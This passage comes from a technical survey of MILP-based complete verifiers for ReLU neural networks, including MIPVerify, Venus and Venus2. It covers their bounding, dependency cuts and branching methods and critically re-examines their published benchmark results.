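| Reluplex | exact distance | 0.0777 | 0.0682 |
| Attack | upper bound | 0.0806 | 0.0811 |

The best proven bounds reach only 41% of the true distance on the smaller network and 36% on the deeper one. The attack's estimate is within 4% of the true distance on the smaller network but 19% too high on the deeper one. For the deeper network, the bound and the attack together only place the distance between about 0.025 and 0.081, which differ by a factor of more than three.

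Tjeng and colleagues ran MIPVerify on the same networks and let every search finish. They report that it was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. They took Reluplex's times from Weng and colleagues, who had measured them on a single processor core, while MIPVerify ran on a machine with eight processors. The hardware could explain part of the difference, but not a factor of 100 or more. MIPVerify also computed exact distances in the L1 and L2 norms, for which Weng and colleagues had no Reluplex results.

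Exact distances still could not be computed for larger networks of this kind. On an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, Fast-Lin proved a mean lower bound of 0.031 in about 0.16 seconds per image, and the attack gave an upper bound of 0.129. Weng and colleagues describe Reluplex as infeasible for networks of this size.

The results depend on the kind of change allowed as well as on the network. In the preprint, Tjeng and Tedrake also restricted the search to blurs, and these searches were fast enough to run on 500 images. Some blur could produce a given wrong digit for only 43% of the image-digit pairs on one of their two networks and 47% on the other. For a small fraction of images, no blur changed the label.

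### Training networks for the verifier

All eleven networks in the main test were trained for robustness. Ten were trained for the radius tested, and the 2 × 200 network was trained for a radius of 0.15. The only networks tested without such training had at most 72 hidden neurons, so the results provide little evidence of how MIPVerify would perform on a larger network trained only for accuracy. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were also weak, mislabeling 39% and 73% of unperturbed test images. At a radius of 8/255, MIPVerify proved only 22.4% of images robust.

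Tjeng and Xiao were also among the researchers who turned this dependence on training into a method. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained networks so that MIPVerify would find them easier. They started from adversarial training and added four measures:

1. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many weights toward zero.
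2. Removal of every weight smaller than 0.001.
3. Removal of ReLUs that rarely switch. If a neuron is active on fewer than 10% of the training images, its output becomes 0 everywhere. If it is inactive on fewer than 10%, its output becomes z everywhere.
4. A penalty on unstable neurons, which they call RS loss.

The last penalty is −tanh(1 + u·l) for each neuron. The product u·l is negative when the neuron is unstable and at least 0 when it is stable, so reducing the penalty moves the bounds u and l to the same side of zero. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, which gives training a gradient to follow.

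Computing bounds with linear programs at every training step would be too slow, so Xiao and colleagues use interval arithmetic. They improve it by cancelling terms that pass through neurons known to be active. For example, if an input x in [0, 1] feeds two neurons that receive x + 2 and 2 − x, plain interval arithmetic bounds the sum of their outputs between 3 and 5. But both neurons are always active, so x cancels and the sum is exactly 4.

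For MNIST at radius 0.1, they added the measures one at a time to the same small convolutional architecture as before:

| Training | Unstable ReLUs | Images proved robust | Mean solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 1,518 | 19% | 2,970 s |
| + weight penalty | 505 | 82.17% | 21.99 s |
| + removal of small weights | 503 | 89.13% | 11.71 s |
| + removal of rarely switching ReLUs | 278 | 91.58% | 6.43 s |
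| + penalty on unstable neurons | 101 | 94.33% | 0.49 s |

The first row covers 100 images, with an hour for each, while the other rows cover all 10,000, with 120 seconds each. Even with 30 times as long per image, MIPVerify could not decide most images for the network trained with plain adversarial training. The adversarially trained convolutional network in the main test was easier to verify because Tjeng and colleagues had also trained it with a weight penalty.

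Xiao and colleagues credit the weight penalty's effect to sparser weights, but the penalty also removed two thirds of the unstable neurons. In the next row, removing small weights nearly halved the solve time and left the number of unstable neurons almost unchanged, so sparse weights help on their own.

They then compared networks with and without the penalty on unstable neurons at five radii. Both versions include the other three measures. The first figure in each range is the share of test images that MIPVerify proved robust, and the second is the share for which it found no counterexample. Times include the bounding before the main solve:

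| Dataset and radius | Robust, without penalty | Robust, with penalty | Test accuracy, without and with | Time per image, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.58–94.45% | 94.33–94.38% | 98.94%, 98.68% | 16.0 s, 5.5 s |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 86.45–90.71% | 89.79–89.98% | 98.40%, 98.10% | 16.6 s, 5.6 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.99–83.83% | 80.68–81.70% | 97.75%, 97.33% | 16.9 s, 7.1 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.53–50.23% | 45.93–47.79% | 64.64%, 61.12% | 88.2 s, 66.1 s |
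| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.09–33.46% | 20.27–22.74% | 50.69%, 40.45% | 156.2 s, 61.2 s |

Xiao and colleagues report that the penalty speeds up verification on MNIST by 4 to 13 times, counting only the main solve. With bounding included, the speedup is 2.4 to 3 times, because bounding takes most of the time once few neurons are unstable.

The penalty nearly tripled the share of CIFAR-10 images proven robust at 8/255, but the network may not have become more robust. Without the penalty, the verifier timed out on more than a quarter of the images, and the true robust share could be anywhere from 7.09% to 31.28%, the upper limit set by a PGD attack. The penalty also lowered test accuracy by ten percentage points.

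MIPVerify's bounds also allow a comparison between certified training and Xiao and colleagues' method. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the small certified network in the main test is robust on exactly 95.62% of images, while Xiao and colleagues' network is robust on at most 94.38%. At radius 0.3, their network does better, with at least 80.68% against 74.21% for certified training. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, certified training is ahead again, with at least 49.80% against at most 47.79%.

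Some queries stayed slow even with few 0/1 variables. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why these queries were slow, and left open what else makes a network hard to verify.

### Verifying several images at once

MIPVerify starts afresh for every image, although a network often processes similar images in similar ways. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use this similarity in BaVerLy, a complete verifier built on MIPVerify's encoding and code. It works as follows:

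1. Run the network on all images of one class and record which neurons are active for each.
2. Group images whose active neurons largely coincide into small batches.
3. For each image in a batch, compute bounds separately up to a chosen layer, as MIPVerify does.
4. Encode the remaining layers in a single MILP for the whole batch and search for a counterexample.
5. If there is none, every image in the batch is robust. Otherwise, run MIPVerify on the one image that the solution points to, remove it from the batch and continue with the rest.

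The joint MILP has one 0/1 variable per image, and exactly one must be 1. The variable set to 1 selects the image whose ranges apply at the chosen layer. It also identifies the suspect image in step 5. If a neuron's output lies in [0, 1] for one image and in [3, 4] for another, the MILP excludes a value of 2, which a single range of [0, 4] would allow. A solution is not yet a counterexample, because the ranges can include combinations of values that no input produces.

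Larger batches save more work but leave more neurons unstable. BaVerLy therefore adjusts the batch size as it runs, based on how many images per second it has verified at each size so far.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen compared BaVerLy with MIPVerify on the first 100 test images of each dataset. Both tools decided every image that the network labels correctly:

| Network | ReLUs | Radius | Robust, of correctly labelled | MIPVerify | BaVerLy |
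|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvMed | 5,704 | 0.03 | 98 of 100 | 31.98 h | 11.96 h |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 3,604 | 0.1 | 69 of 88 | 27.86 h | 19.33 h |
| MNIST, 5 × 100 | 500 | 0.03 | 84 of 92 | 11.71 h | 4.85 h |
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 600 | 0.03 | 80 of 92 | 18.85 h | 11.80 h |
| CIFAR-10, ConvMed | 7,144 | 0.001 | 49 of 50 | 4.03 h | 2.43 h |

On sets of 100 images from a single class, where similar images are easier to find, BaVerLy was 2.3 times as fast as MIPVerify on average and 4.1 times as fast at best.

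MIPVerify took about 19 minutes per image on ConvMed at a radius of 0.03, although it had averaged 3.52 seconds at 0.1 on the certified network of similar size. The networks here were adversarially trained, which probably left many more neurons unstable. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen also describe MIPVerify as bounding neurons with full MILPs, the slowest of its three procedures. They do not report how BaVerLy compares with MIPVerify when both use linear programs for the bounds, as MIPVerify did in Tjeng and colleagues' tests.

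The CIFAR-10 radius of 0.001 is also very small, about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 pixel scale and an eighth of the smaller radius Tjeng and colleagues used in their CIFAR-10 tests.

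## Venus: using dependencies between neurons, 2020

MIPVerify saves time by removing 0/1 variables before the search begins. This helps less on networks that keep many unstable neurons even with tight bounds. In *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020) keep the remaining variables and try to reduce the number of combinations the solver must search. Two unstable neurons often cannot take all four pairs of states, and excluding the impossible pairs shrinks the search.

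Venus comes from Imperial College London, where Lomuscio had earlier worked on NSVerify. Besides using dependencies between neurons, Venus gains speed by splitting the input region and adding cuts that tighten the LP relaxation.

### When one neuron's state forces another's

A dependency exists when fixing one unstable neuron as active or inactive forces the state of another. Botoeva and colleagues explain this with an example that contains the small network from earlier sections, including the third hidden neuron, whose input is y = h1 − h2.

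Interval arithmetic leaves the third neuron unstable, because h2 can be as high as 1 and this gives y a lower bound of −1. If the solver fixes h2 as inactive, its output is 0 and its contribution to the bound disappears:

−1 − (−1)(1) = 0.

Now y cannot be negative, so the third neuron must be active. (The caption of their figure has "inactive" here, but their calculation gives "active".)

A full MILP showed earlier that the third neuron is active for every input. The dependency proves this only for branches where h2 is inactive, but it needs just one subtraction.

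There are eight ways to set the three 0/1 variables a1, a2 and a3, and the dependency rules out the two with a2 = a3 = 0. However many unstable neurons there are, a dependency excludes one of the four pairs of states for two of them, and so a quarter of all assignments. A second dependency between two other neurons removes a quarter of the rest, which leaves 9/16 of the original assignments.

The time saved is not necessarily proportional to these fractions. The remaining assignments cover every input that the excluded ones do, and the solver might have ruled out many of the excluded ones quickly anyway.

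### Dependencies within a layer

For two neurons in the same layer, Venus checks what values one neuron's input can take when the other's is exactly 0. Call the neurons p and q, and their inputs zp and zq. Each kind of dependency has its own test:

| Dependency | zp when zq = 0 | zq when zp = 0 | Excluded pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| p active forces q inactive | always negative | always negative | both active |
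| p inactive forces q active | always positive | always positive | both inactive |
| p active forces q active | always negative | always positive | p active, q inactive |
| p inactive forces q inactive | always positive | always negative | p inactive, q active |

The tests work because both inputs are linear functions of the previous layer's outputs. If those outputs range over a box, the possible pairs (zp, zq) form a convex region in the plane. The two axes divide the plane into four quadrants, one for each pair of states. Since both neurons are unstable, the region crosses both axes. If it touches neither of the two half-axes that border a quadrant, it contains no points in that quadrant.

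The small network gives an example if x1 ranges over [0.1, 1] instead of [0, 1]. Its first two neurons, with inputs z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x2 − x1, are still unstable. When z2 = 0, x2 equals x1, so z1 = 2·x1 is between 0.2 and 2. When z1 = 0, x2 equals −x1, so z2 = −2·x1 is between −2 and −0.2. This matches the last row of the table, so if the first neuron is inactive, the second must be inactive too.

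With the original range, both intervals would include 0, and the tests would find no dependency because they require strictly positive or negative values. The tests can also miss dependencies in deeper layers, where the box of possible outputs is larger than the set of outputs the network can produce.

### Dependencies between layers

For neurons in consecutive layers, the tests generalise the subtraction in the first example. Let u_q be the highest output of a neuron q, let w be the weight from q to a neuron r in the next layer, and let l_r and u_r be the bounds on r's input. Then:

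- q inactive forces r inactive if u_r − w·u_q ≤ 0.
- q inactive forces r active if l_r − w·u_q ≥ 0.

For example, suppose r's input lies between −3 and 2, w = 2.5 and u_q = 1. Without q's contribution, the upper bound drops to 2 − 2.5 × 1 = −0.5, so r is inactive.

There are no corresponding tests for an active q. An active neuron can still output anything from 0 to u_q, so fixing it as active does not change the interval bounds on the next layer. An active q may still determine the state of r. In the small network, y = 2·x1 whenever h2 is active, so the third neuron is active too, but interval arithmetic cannot show this.

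The subtraction is only safe if l_r and u_r are interval bounds computed directly from the outputs of the layer below. Suppose the third neuron received y − 0.2 instead of y. Its interval lower bound would be −1.2, and removing h2's contribution would give −0.2, so there would be no dependency. This is correct, because at x1 = 0 and x2 = −0.5 both h2 and the third neuron are inactive. But the tighter LP bound is about −0.87, and adding 1 to it gives 0.13. The test would then wrongly imply that the third neuron must be active, and a cut based on this could remove a real counterexample.

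Botoeva and colleagues do not state this condition, and they recommend combining the tests with bounds tighter than those from interval arithmetic. They do not say which bounds the code uses for the subtraction, so the example shows that the description is incomplete, not necessarily that the tool is wrong.

Venus does not search for dependencies between non-consecutive layers. Botoeva and colleagues argue that any assignment that satisfies all the dependencies between consecutive layers also satisfies these longer ones. This holds for chains. If p forces q and q forces r, those two dependencies already exclude every assignment in which p is in its triggering state but r is not in the state that q forces.

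However, p can influence r without fixing any intermediate neuron. Suppose p's output lies in [0, 1], and a neuron q in the next layer receives p + k − 0.5, where k is another output that varies independently over [0, 1]. A neuron r in the layer after that receives q's output minus 1. If p is inactive, q's input still ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so q stays unstable. But q's output is now at most 0.5, so r receives at most −0.5 and must be inactive. No dependency between consecutive layers excludes the assignment with p inactive and both q and r active. The claim therefore seems too strong, although missing a dependency only slows verification and cannot produce a wrong answer.

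### Adding a dependency to the MILP

In the small network, the dependency becomes the cut

1 − a3 ≤ a2.

The cut forces a3 = 1 when a2 = 0 and has no effect when a2 = 1. If an active q forced r to be inactive, the cut would be a_r ≤ 1 − a_q.

The cut also improves the relaxation once the solver has set a2 = 0, because it forces a3 = 1, which makes the third neuron's output exactly y. Without the cut, the neuron keeps its original bounds of −1 and 2, and its relaxed output can reach 2/3 when y = 0. Before the solver branches, the cut may do little, since fractional values such as a2 = a3 = 0.5 satisfy it.

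Venus looks for dependencies during the search, not before it. At the start, most neurons are unstable and have wide ranges, so fixing one of them rarely settles another. Further down the tree, the solver has fixed more neurons and the ranges are narrower. Venus uses a callback, a function of its own that Gurobi runs at certain points in the search, to do the following:

1. Read which neurons the solver has already fixed on the current branch.
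2. Set the output of every neuron fixed as inactive to 0 and recompute the bounds of those still unstable.
3. Test pairs of unstable neurons in the same layer and in consecutive layers.
4. Add a cut for each dependency found.

A dependency found this way may rely on the states that the solver has already fixed. On another branch, where those neurons have other states, the bounds may be wider and the dependency may not hold. The cut therefore includes extra terms that switch it off elsewhere. Suppose the solver had set a5 = 0 and a6 = 1 before Venus found the dependency between a2 and a3. The cut would then be

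1 − a3 ≤ a2 + a5 + (1 − a6).

On the current branch, the last two terms are 0 and the cut works as before. If a5 = 1 or a6 = 0, the right side is at least 1, and the cut excludes nothing because the left side never exceeds 1. Botoeva and colleagues prove both properties for all dependency cuts. A cut found deep in the tree therefore removes a quarter of the assignments below that point and none elsewhere.

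The extra terms cover every neuron fixed so far, including those unrelated to the dependency. A cut with fewer terms would apply to more branches. In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), Zhou, Brix and colleagues shorten similar cuts in α,β-CROWN. They start with a subproblem that the verifier has already proved safe and exclude its combination of neuron states from the rest of the search. They then drop the neurons that contributed least to the proof and check whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the shorter cut is valid and excludes more combinations.

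The time needed for dependency analysis grows with the number of layers and the square of the largest layer's size. Extra cuts also make each relaxation slower to solve. In tests on 100 MNIST images, Venus was fastest when it ran the analysis in only about one of every 4,000 to 7,000 callbacks. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) reports that by then Venus also used dependencies to divide a query into subproblems with fewer 0/1 variables.

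### Tighter bounds and ideal cuts

Venus computes its bounds with symbolic interval propagation, which passes linear equations in the network's inputs, rather than plain ranges, from layer to layer. Terms that pass through active neurons can then cancel, as in Xiao and colleagues' improved interval arithmetic.

A single equation cannot describe an unstable neuron, so Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, enclose its output between the same two parallel lines that Fast-Lin uses. This keeps the bounds dependent on the inputs. They report that it removed, on average, 59.64% more of the overestimate than an earlier method that replaced an unstable neuron's equation with a plain range.

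The "ideal" cuts address a weakness that Tjeng and colleagues had pointed out: the big-M encoding ignores the bounds on a neuron's individual inputs. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, show what this loses with a neuron that receives

z = x1 + x2 − 1.5,

where x1 and x2 both lie in [0, 1]. The range of z is [−1.5, 0.5]. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, z is −0.5 and the neuron outputs 0, but the big-M relaxation allows an output of up to 0.25.

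Here y again stands for a neuron's output, and a for its 0/1 variable. The big-M encoding requires y ≤ 0.5a and y ≤ x1 + x2 − 1.5a. Anderson and colleagues add two inequalities:

- y ≤ x1 − 0.5a
- y ≤ x2 − 0.5a

If a = 1, the second inequality, y ≤ x2 − 0.5a, becomes y ≤ x2 − 0.5, which is valid because x1 never exceeds 1. If a = 0, it becomes y ≤ x2, which is valid because y is then 0. Adding y ≤ x2 − 0.5a to y ≤ 0.5a gives 2y ≤ x2, so at x2 = 0 the relaxation now allows only the correct output of 0.

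The gap can be much larger with more inputs. If a neuron sums 100 inputs, each in [−1, 1], and half of them are 1 and half are −1, its true output is 0. The big-M relaxation allows an output of 50, while the tightest possible relaxation allows only 0.

In general, each subset of a neuron's inputs has its own inequality. Let w_i be the weight of input x_i, b the constant, and L_i and U_i the values of x_i that make w_i·x_i lowest and highest. For a subset I, the inequality is

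y ≤ Σ w_i(x_i − L_i(1 − a)) + (b + Σ w_i·U_i)a,

where the first sum runs over the inputs in I and the second over the others. Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, these inequalities give the tightest possible relaxation of one neuron whose inputs range independently over a box. The relaxation of the whole network can still be loose.

A neuron with n inputs has 2ⁿ such inequalities, too many to list in advance, but a solver needs only those that its current fractional solution violates. A program can find the most violated one in time proportional to n by going through the inputs once and putting x_i in I whenever w_i(x_i − L_i(1 − a)) is smaller than w_i·U_i·a.

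Anderson and colleagues tested these cuts on two small convolutional MNIST networks at radius 0.1. For each of 100 images, they picked a wrong label at random and had Gurobi find the largest margin by which it could outscore the correct one. Gurobi used one thread and had 30 minutes per query. The times are geometric means:

| Cuts added to the big-M encoding | Ordinary training | Training with a weight penalty |
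|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800 s | 1,646 s |
| Gurobi's general cuts | 1,233 s | 435 s |
| Ideal cuts only | 174 s | 9 s |

On the network with ordinary training, Gurobi timed out on all 100 queries without cuts and on 79 with its own cuts. With the ideal cuts, it was seven times as fast as with its own cuts on this network, and 47 times as fast on the network trained with a weight penalty.

### Splitting the input region

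Before it builds any MILP, Venus may divide the input region into smaller boxes. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds, which leave fewer neurons unstable. The whole region is safe if every box is safe, and unsafe if any box contains a counterexample.

To decide where to split, Venus uses the stability ratio, which is the share of neurons that are stable in a given region. It tries cutting the range of each input in half, computes the stability ratio of the two halves, and chooses the input with the highest average. It then compares scores to decide whether the split is worthwhile. The score of a region p at depth d is

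(stability ratio of p − stability ratio of the original region) / d^(1/m),

where the original region has depth 1 and m is a setting chosen by the user. Venus splits p only if the average score of the two halves is higher than p's own score. It also stops splitting once the stability ratio passes a fixed cutoff.

A larger m makes splitting more likely. Suppose a region at depth 2 has a stability ratio ten percentage points above that of the original region. To justify another split, the stability ratios of its two halves must average more than about 11.1 points above the original region's if m = 4, but only about 10.2 points if m = 20.

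Input splitting works well for networks with few inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, but doing the same for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image would give 2⁷⁸⁴. Wang and colleagues had also found that input splitting quickly becomes less effective as the number of inputs grows. Venus therefore relies mainly on splitting for small control networks and on the MILP search for images.

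Splitting and solving run in parallel. Splitter processes divide the region and place the subproblems in a queue. Worker processes take subproblems from the queue, encode them as MILPs and solve them with Gurobi 8.1, adding the dependency cuts and ideal cuts through callbacks. Venus stops as soon as a worker finds a counterexample. It proves the property only when the workers have shown that no subproblem has one.

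### Tests against three other verifiers

Botoeva and colleagues compared Venus with NSVerify, Neurify and Marabou. Neurify, by Wang and colleagues, first tries to prove the property with symbolic bounds. If that fails, it splits the unstable neuron with the most influence on the output into an active and an inactive case, and checks both cases with linear programs. Marabou is the successor to Reluplex.

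The tests used three benchmarks:

- **MNIST:** robustness at radius 0.05 on 100 randomly chosen images, for a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons.
- **CIFAR-10:** robustness at radius 0.01 on 100 randomly chosen images, for a network with hidden layers of 1,024, 512 and 512 neurons.
- **ACAS Xu:** 172 queries on 45 small networks that give steering advice to unmanned aircraft to avoid collisions.

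Each query had a limit of one hour, and each benchmark a limit of 24 hours per tool, on a computer with four cores and 16 GB of memory. The table shows how many queries each tool solved and the total time reported:

| Tool | MNIST, of 100 | CIFAR-10, of 100 | ACAS Xu, of 172 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 100 in 5,953 s | 100 in 857 s | 170 in 19,643 s |
| NSVerify | 95 in 26,907 s | 100 in 6,899 s | 6 in 86,400 s |
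| Neurify | 65 in 126,007 s | 76 in 87,178 s | 167 in 23,629 s |
| Marabou | 0 in 86,400 s | 0 in 86,400 s | 156 in 140,917 s |

On every benchmark, Venus solved at least as many queries as any other tool and had the lowest total time. It decided every query on the two image benchmarks.

However, the total times exaggerate Venus's advantage over Neurify. Neurify ran out of memory on 35 MNIST queries, and Botoeva and colleagues counted each as a 3,600-second timeout. These timeouts account for 126,000 of Neurify's 126,007 seconds, so it solved the other 65 queries in about seven seconds altogether. On CIFAR-10, 24 unsolved queries account for 86,400 of its 87,178 seconds.

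A fairer measure of speed is the mean time on queries that the three best tools all solved. The numbers of shared queries follow from dividing the reported total times by the means:

| Benchmark | Shared queries | Venus | NSVerify | Neurify | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 63 | 9.10 s | 39.9 s | 0.11 s | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 76 | 7.36 s | 45.5 s | 10.2 s | – |
| ACAS Xu | 152 | 36.4 s | – | 16.8 s | 498 s |

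By this measure, Neurify was about 80 times as fast as Venus on MNIST and twice as fast on ACAS Xu. But Venus could also solve the queries on which Neurify failed. Botoeva and colleagues write that Neurify was faster at finding counterexamples and Venus at proving properties, but their tables don't separate the two kinds of result.

Marabou's low scores on the image benchmarks and NSVerify's on ACAS Xu also need careful interpretation. A total time of exactly 86,400 seconds means the tool reached the 24-hour limit. If the queries ran one after another, 24 one-hour timeouts would use up that limit. Marabou may therefore have attempted only 24 of the 100 images in each set, and NSVerify no more than about 30 of the 172 ACAS Xu queries.

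The tools also had different parallelism settings. On the image benchmarks, Venus ran two splitters and two workers, while Neurify was limited to one thread. On ACAS Xu, Venus ran two splitters and four workers, and Neurify had two threads. More threads might have made Neurify faster, but would not have solved its memory problem.

Botoeva and colleagues claim speedups of at least an order of magnitude over competing methods. In total time, Venus was 4.5 times as fast as NSVerify on MNIST, 8 times as fast on CIFAR-10, and only 1.2 times as fast as Neurify on ACAS Xu. Most of the larger speedups were over tools that failed on many queries or reached the 24-hour limit.

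Botoeva and colleagues cite MIPVerify but did not test it, which is the most important omission from their experiments. The only plain MILP verifier they tested was NSVerify. Tighter bounds can make some dependencies redundant, as the full MILP bounds do in the small network, so a comparison with MIPVerify on the same networks could have shown how much dependency analysis adds once the bounds are tight.

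The image results also cover only one network per dataset, each tested on 100 images, whereas MIPVerify's main test used 10,000 images per network. Venus's lead over NSVerify on MNIST is only five images.

### Which techniques made the difference

For the MNIST benchmark, Botoeva and colleagues also ran Venus with different combinations of its techniques. The mean times cover the 97 images that every version solved:

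| Techniques added to the big-M encoding | Solved | Mean time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 38.2 s | 13,555 s |
| Input splitting | 98 | 42.6 s | 11,410 s |
| Ideal cuts | 100 | 36.0 s | 6,778 s |
| Input splitting and ideal cuts | 100 | 36.8 s | 8,278 s |
| Dependencies between layers | 99 | 30.1 s | 8,561 s |
| Dependencies within layers | 98 | 33.0 s | 10,427 s |
| Both kinds of dependencies | 98 | 25.8 s | 9,729 s |
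| All techniques | 100 | 26.5 s | 5,953 s |

Dependencies reduced the mean time by about a third, while ideal cuts reduced it by only 6%. But Venus did not solve the last two images with both kinds of dependencies alone, and adding ideal cuts let it solve them. Dependencies between layers let Venus solve one more image, but it no longer solved that image when dependencies within layers were added. With so few hard images, differences of one or two may be due to chance.

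The ideal cuts had little effect on the mean time, whereas Anderson and colleagues found large speedups. Their networks were smaller and convolutional, and Gurobi had to find the exact largest margin, while Venus only checks whether a counterexample exists. They also turned off Gurobi's own cuts when they used the ideal ones, and searched for violated inequalities more systematically than Venus, which adds cuts in only a fraction of its callbacks.

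Input splitting made the typical MNIST query slower and reduced the total time only because of one image. If unsolved queries again count as 3,600 seconds each, Venus took about 2,650 seconds on that image without splitting and 80 seconds with it.

Botoeva and colleagues attribute Venus's lead over NSVerify on the image benchmarks to the combination of dependencies and ideal cuts. On MNIST, the ablation only partly supports this. Venus took half as much total time as NSVerify even without any of the added techniques, which then reduced the time by a further factor of 2.3. The initial halving must have another source, perhaps Venus's symbolic bounds.

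Venus ran on ACAS Xu with dependency analysis turned off. Its good result there therefore shows the value of combining input splitting with a MILP solver, but not whether dependency analysis helps.

### The hardest radii

Botoeva and colleagues also varied the perturbation radius from 0.01 to 0.2 for 100 MNIST images. Venus averaged less than 90 seconds per image at every radius and was slowest between 0.05 and 0.07.

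At small radii, few neurons are unstable, and at large radii, most images have counterexamples, which end the search early. At intermediate radii, many images are robust, but the bounds are too loose to prove this quickly. The comparison with the other tools at 0.05 therefore used one of the harder radii for this network.

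## Dependency-based branching and tests by others, from 2021

Venus adds the dependencies it finds to the MILP as cuts, but Gurobi still chooses which neuron to branch on next, so how much the cuts help depends on how the solver uses them. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2021) move part of this choice out of the solver in *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching*. Their tool, Venus2, looks for the neuron whose state fixes the states of the most other neurons. It then splits the query into two cases, with this neuron active or inactive, and passes the resulting smaller MILPs to Gurobi.

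### Choosing a neuron to split on

Venus2 records the dependencies in a graph where each unstable neuron appears twice, once as active and once as inactive. An arrow from "p active" to "q inactive" means that fixing p as active forces q to be inactive. Venus2 finds the arrows with the tests that Botoeva and colleagues developed for Venus. It then follows them from each state as far as they lead, so it also counts neurons that are fixed indirectly.

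A neuron's dependency degree is the number of states reached from its active state plus the number reached from its inactive state, including the two starting states. Venus2 splits on the neuron with the highest degree.

The small network with three hidden neurons has two dependencies when x1 ranges over [0.1, 1]. If the first neuron is inactive, so is the second, and if the second is inactive, the third is active. Both also work in reverse: an active second neuron forces the first to be active, and an inactive third neuron forces the second to be active. The table shows what each possible split would fix, and how many on/off settings of the remaining neurons Gurobi might have to search:

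| Split on | Also fixed if active | Also fixed if inactive | Settings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | nothing | second and third | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Second neuron | first | third | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Third neuron | nothing | first and second | 4 + 1 = 5 |

Without a split there are eight settings. All three neurons have a degree of 4, so Venus2 could pick any of them, although splitting on the second leaves the fewest settings. The degree measures only how many neurons a split fixes, not how evenly they are divided between the two cases.

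This can matter more in larger networks. With 20 unstable neurons, a split that fixes five neurons in each case leaves 65,536 settings in total. A split that fixes one neuron in one case and nine in the other leaves 526,336, about eight times as many. Kouvaros and Lomuscio present the degree only as a heuristic, and a poor choice slows verification but doesn't make the answer wrong.

Sometimes the arrows from one neuron's state imply that another neuron must be both active and inactive. No input can produce such a case, so Venus2 discards it without calling the solver.

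### When Venus2 splits and when it calls Gurobi

Many queries are easy enough that splitting them only adds work. Venus2 therefore gives Gurobi a chance to solve the whole query first:

1. Encode the query as a single MILP and start Gurobi.
2. If Gurobi finishes before it has explored a preset number of subproblems, return its answer.
3. Otherwise, return to the original query, build the dependency graph and split on the neuron with the highest degree.
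4. Split the resulting queries in the same way until they reach a preset depth.
5. Have Gurobi solve the remaining queries, several at a time. The property holds if it holds in all of them.

Each level of splitting can double the number of queries, so a depth of 7 can produce more than a hundred MILPs.

Neurons that Venus2 has fixed no longer need 0/1 variables. If Venus2 splits the small network on its second neuron, each of the two MILPs has one 0/1 variable instead of three.

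When a split makes a neuron inactive, the MILP must also require z ≤ 0 for that neuron. Otherwise, the solver could set the neuron's output to 0 even for an input that makes z positive. A neuron that is inactive because of a dependency doesn't need this constraint, because the dependency already guarantees z ≤ 0.

Building the graph can take a long time in wide networks. For L layers of at most S neurons each, Kouvaros and Lomuscio give a worst-case time on the order of L·S³·(L + S) to choose one neuron. When the layers are much wider than the network is deep, doubling their width can make this step take about 16 times as long. Venus2 therefore makes several splits with the same graph. Once no remaining neuron has a dependency, it recomputes the bounds, taking the fixed neurons into account, and builds a new graph.

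### Results on ACAS Xu and MNIST

Kouvaros and Lomuscio compared Venus2 with seven other verifiers, including MIPVerify and the original Venus. They ran 186 queries on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. They also tested three fully connected MNIST networks, with two, four and six layers of 256 ReLUs, using 25 correctly classified images per network at radii of 0.02 and 0.05. Each query had a 30-minute limit on a four-core computer, and all the MILP tools used Gurobi 9.2.

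The table gives the number of queries solved and the mean time for four of the tools, with each unsolved query counted as 1,800 seconds. The fourth, nnenum, follows sets of inputs through the network and splits them at unstable neurons, without a MILP solver:

| Benchmark | Radius | Venus2 | Venus | MIPVerify | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, of 186 | – | 186, 11.3 s | 184, 123 s | 125, 807 s | 186, 1.8 s |
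| MNIST, 2 layers, of 25 | 0.02 | 25, 0.3 s | 25, 0.6 s | 25, 0.3 s | 25, 1.7 s |
| MNIST, 2 layers, of 25 | 0.05 | 25, 2.8 s | 25, 5.5 s | 25, 2.9 s | 25, 19.1 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers, of 25 | 0.02 | 25, 4.3 s | 24, 83.6 s | 25, 20.9 s | 24, 96.5 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers, of 25 | 0.05 | 25, 383 s | 3, 1,603 s | 6, 1,407 s | 6, 1,268 s |
| MNIST, 6 layers, of 25 | 0.02 | 25, 121 s | 9, 1,112 s | 19, 363 s | 21, 293 s |
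| MNIST, 6 layers, of 25 | 0.05 | 25, 606 s | 3, 1,595 s | 0, 1,800 s | 6, 1,271 s |

Venus2 was the only tool to solve all 336 queries. On the six-layer network at 0.05, the next best tool was VeriNet, also developed at Imperial College, which solved 8 of 25 queries.

Some of the published counts are wrong. For five of the seven other tools, the stated total differs from the sum of the individual results by 2 to 19 queries. The largest difference is for ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, which supposedly solved 22 of the 25 queries on the four-layer network at 0.05, with a mean time of 1,688 seconds. The correct number is probably 3, which would fit a mean so close to the time limit and make ERAN's total add up.

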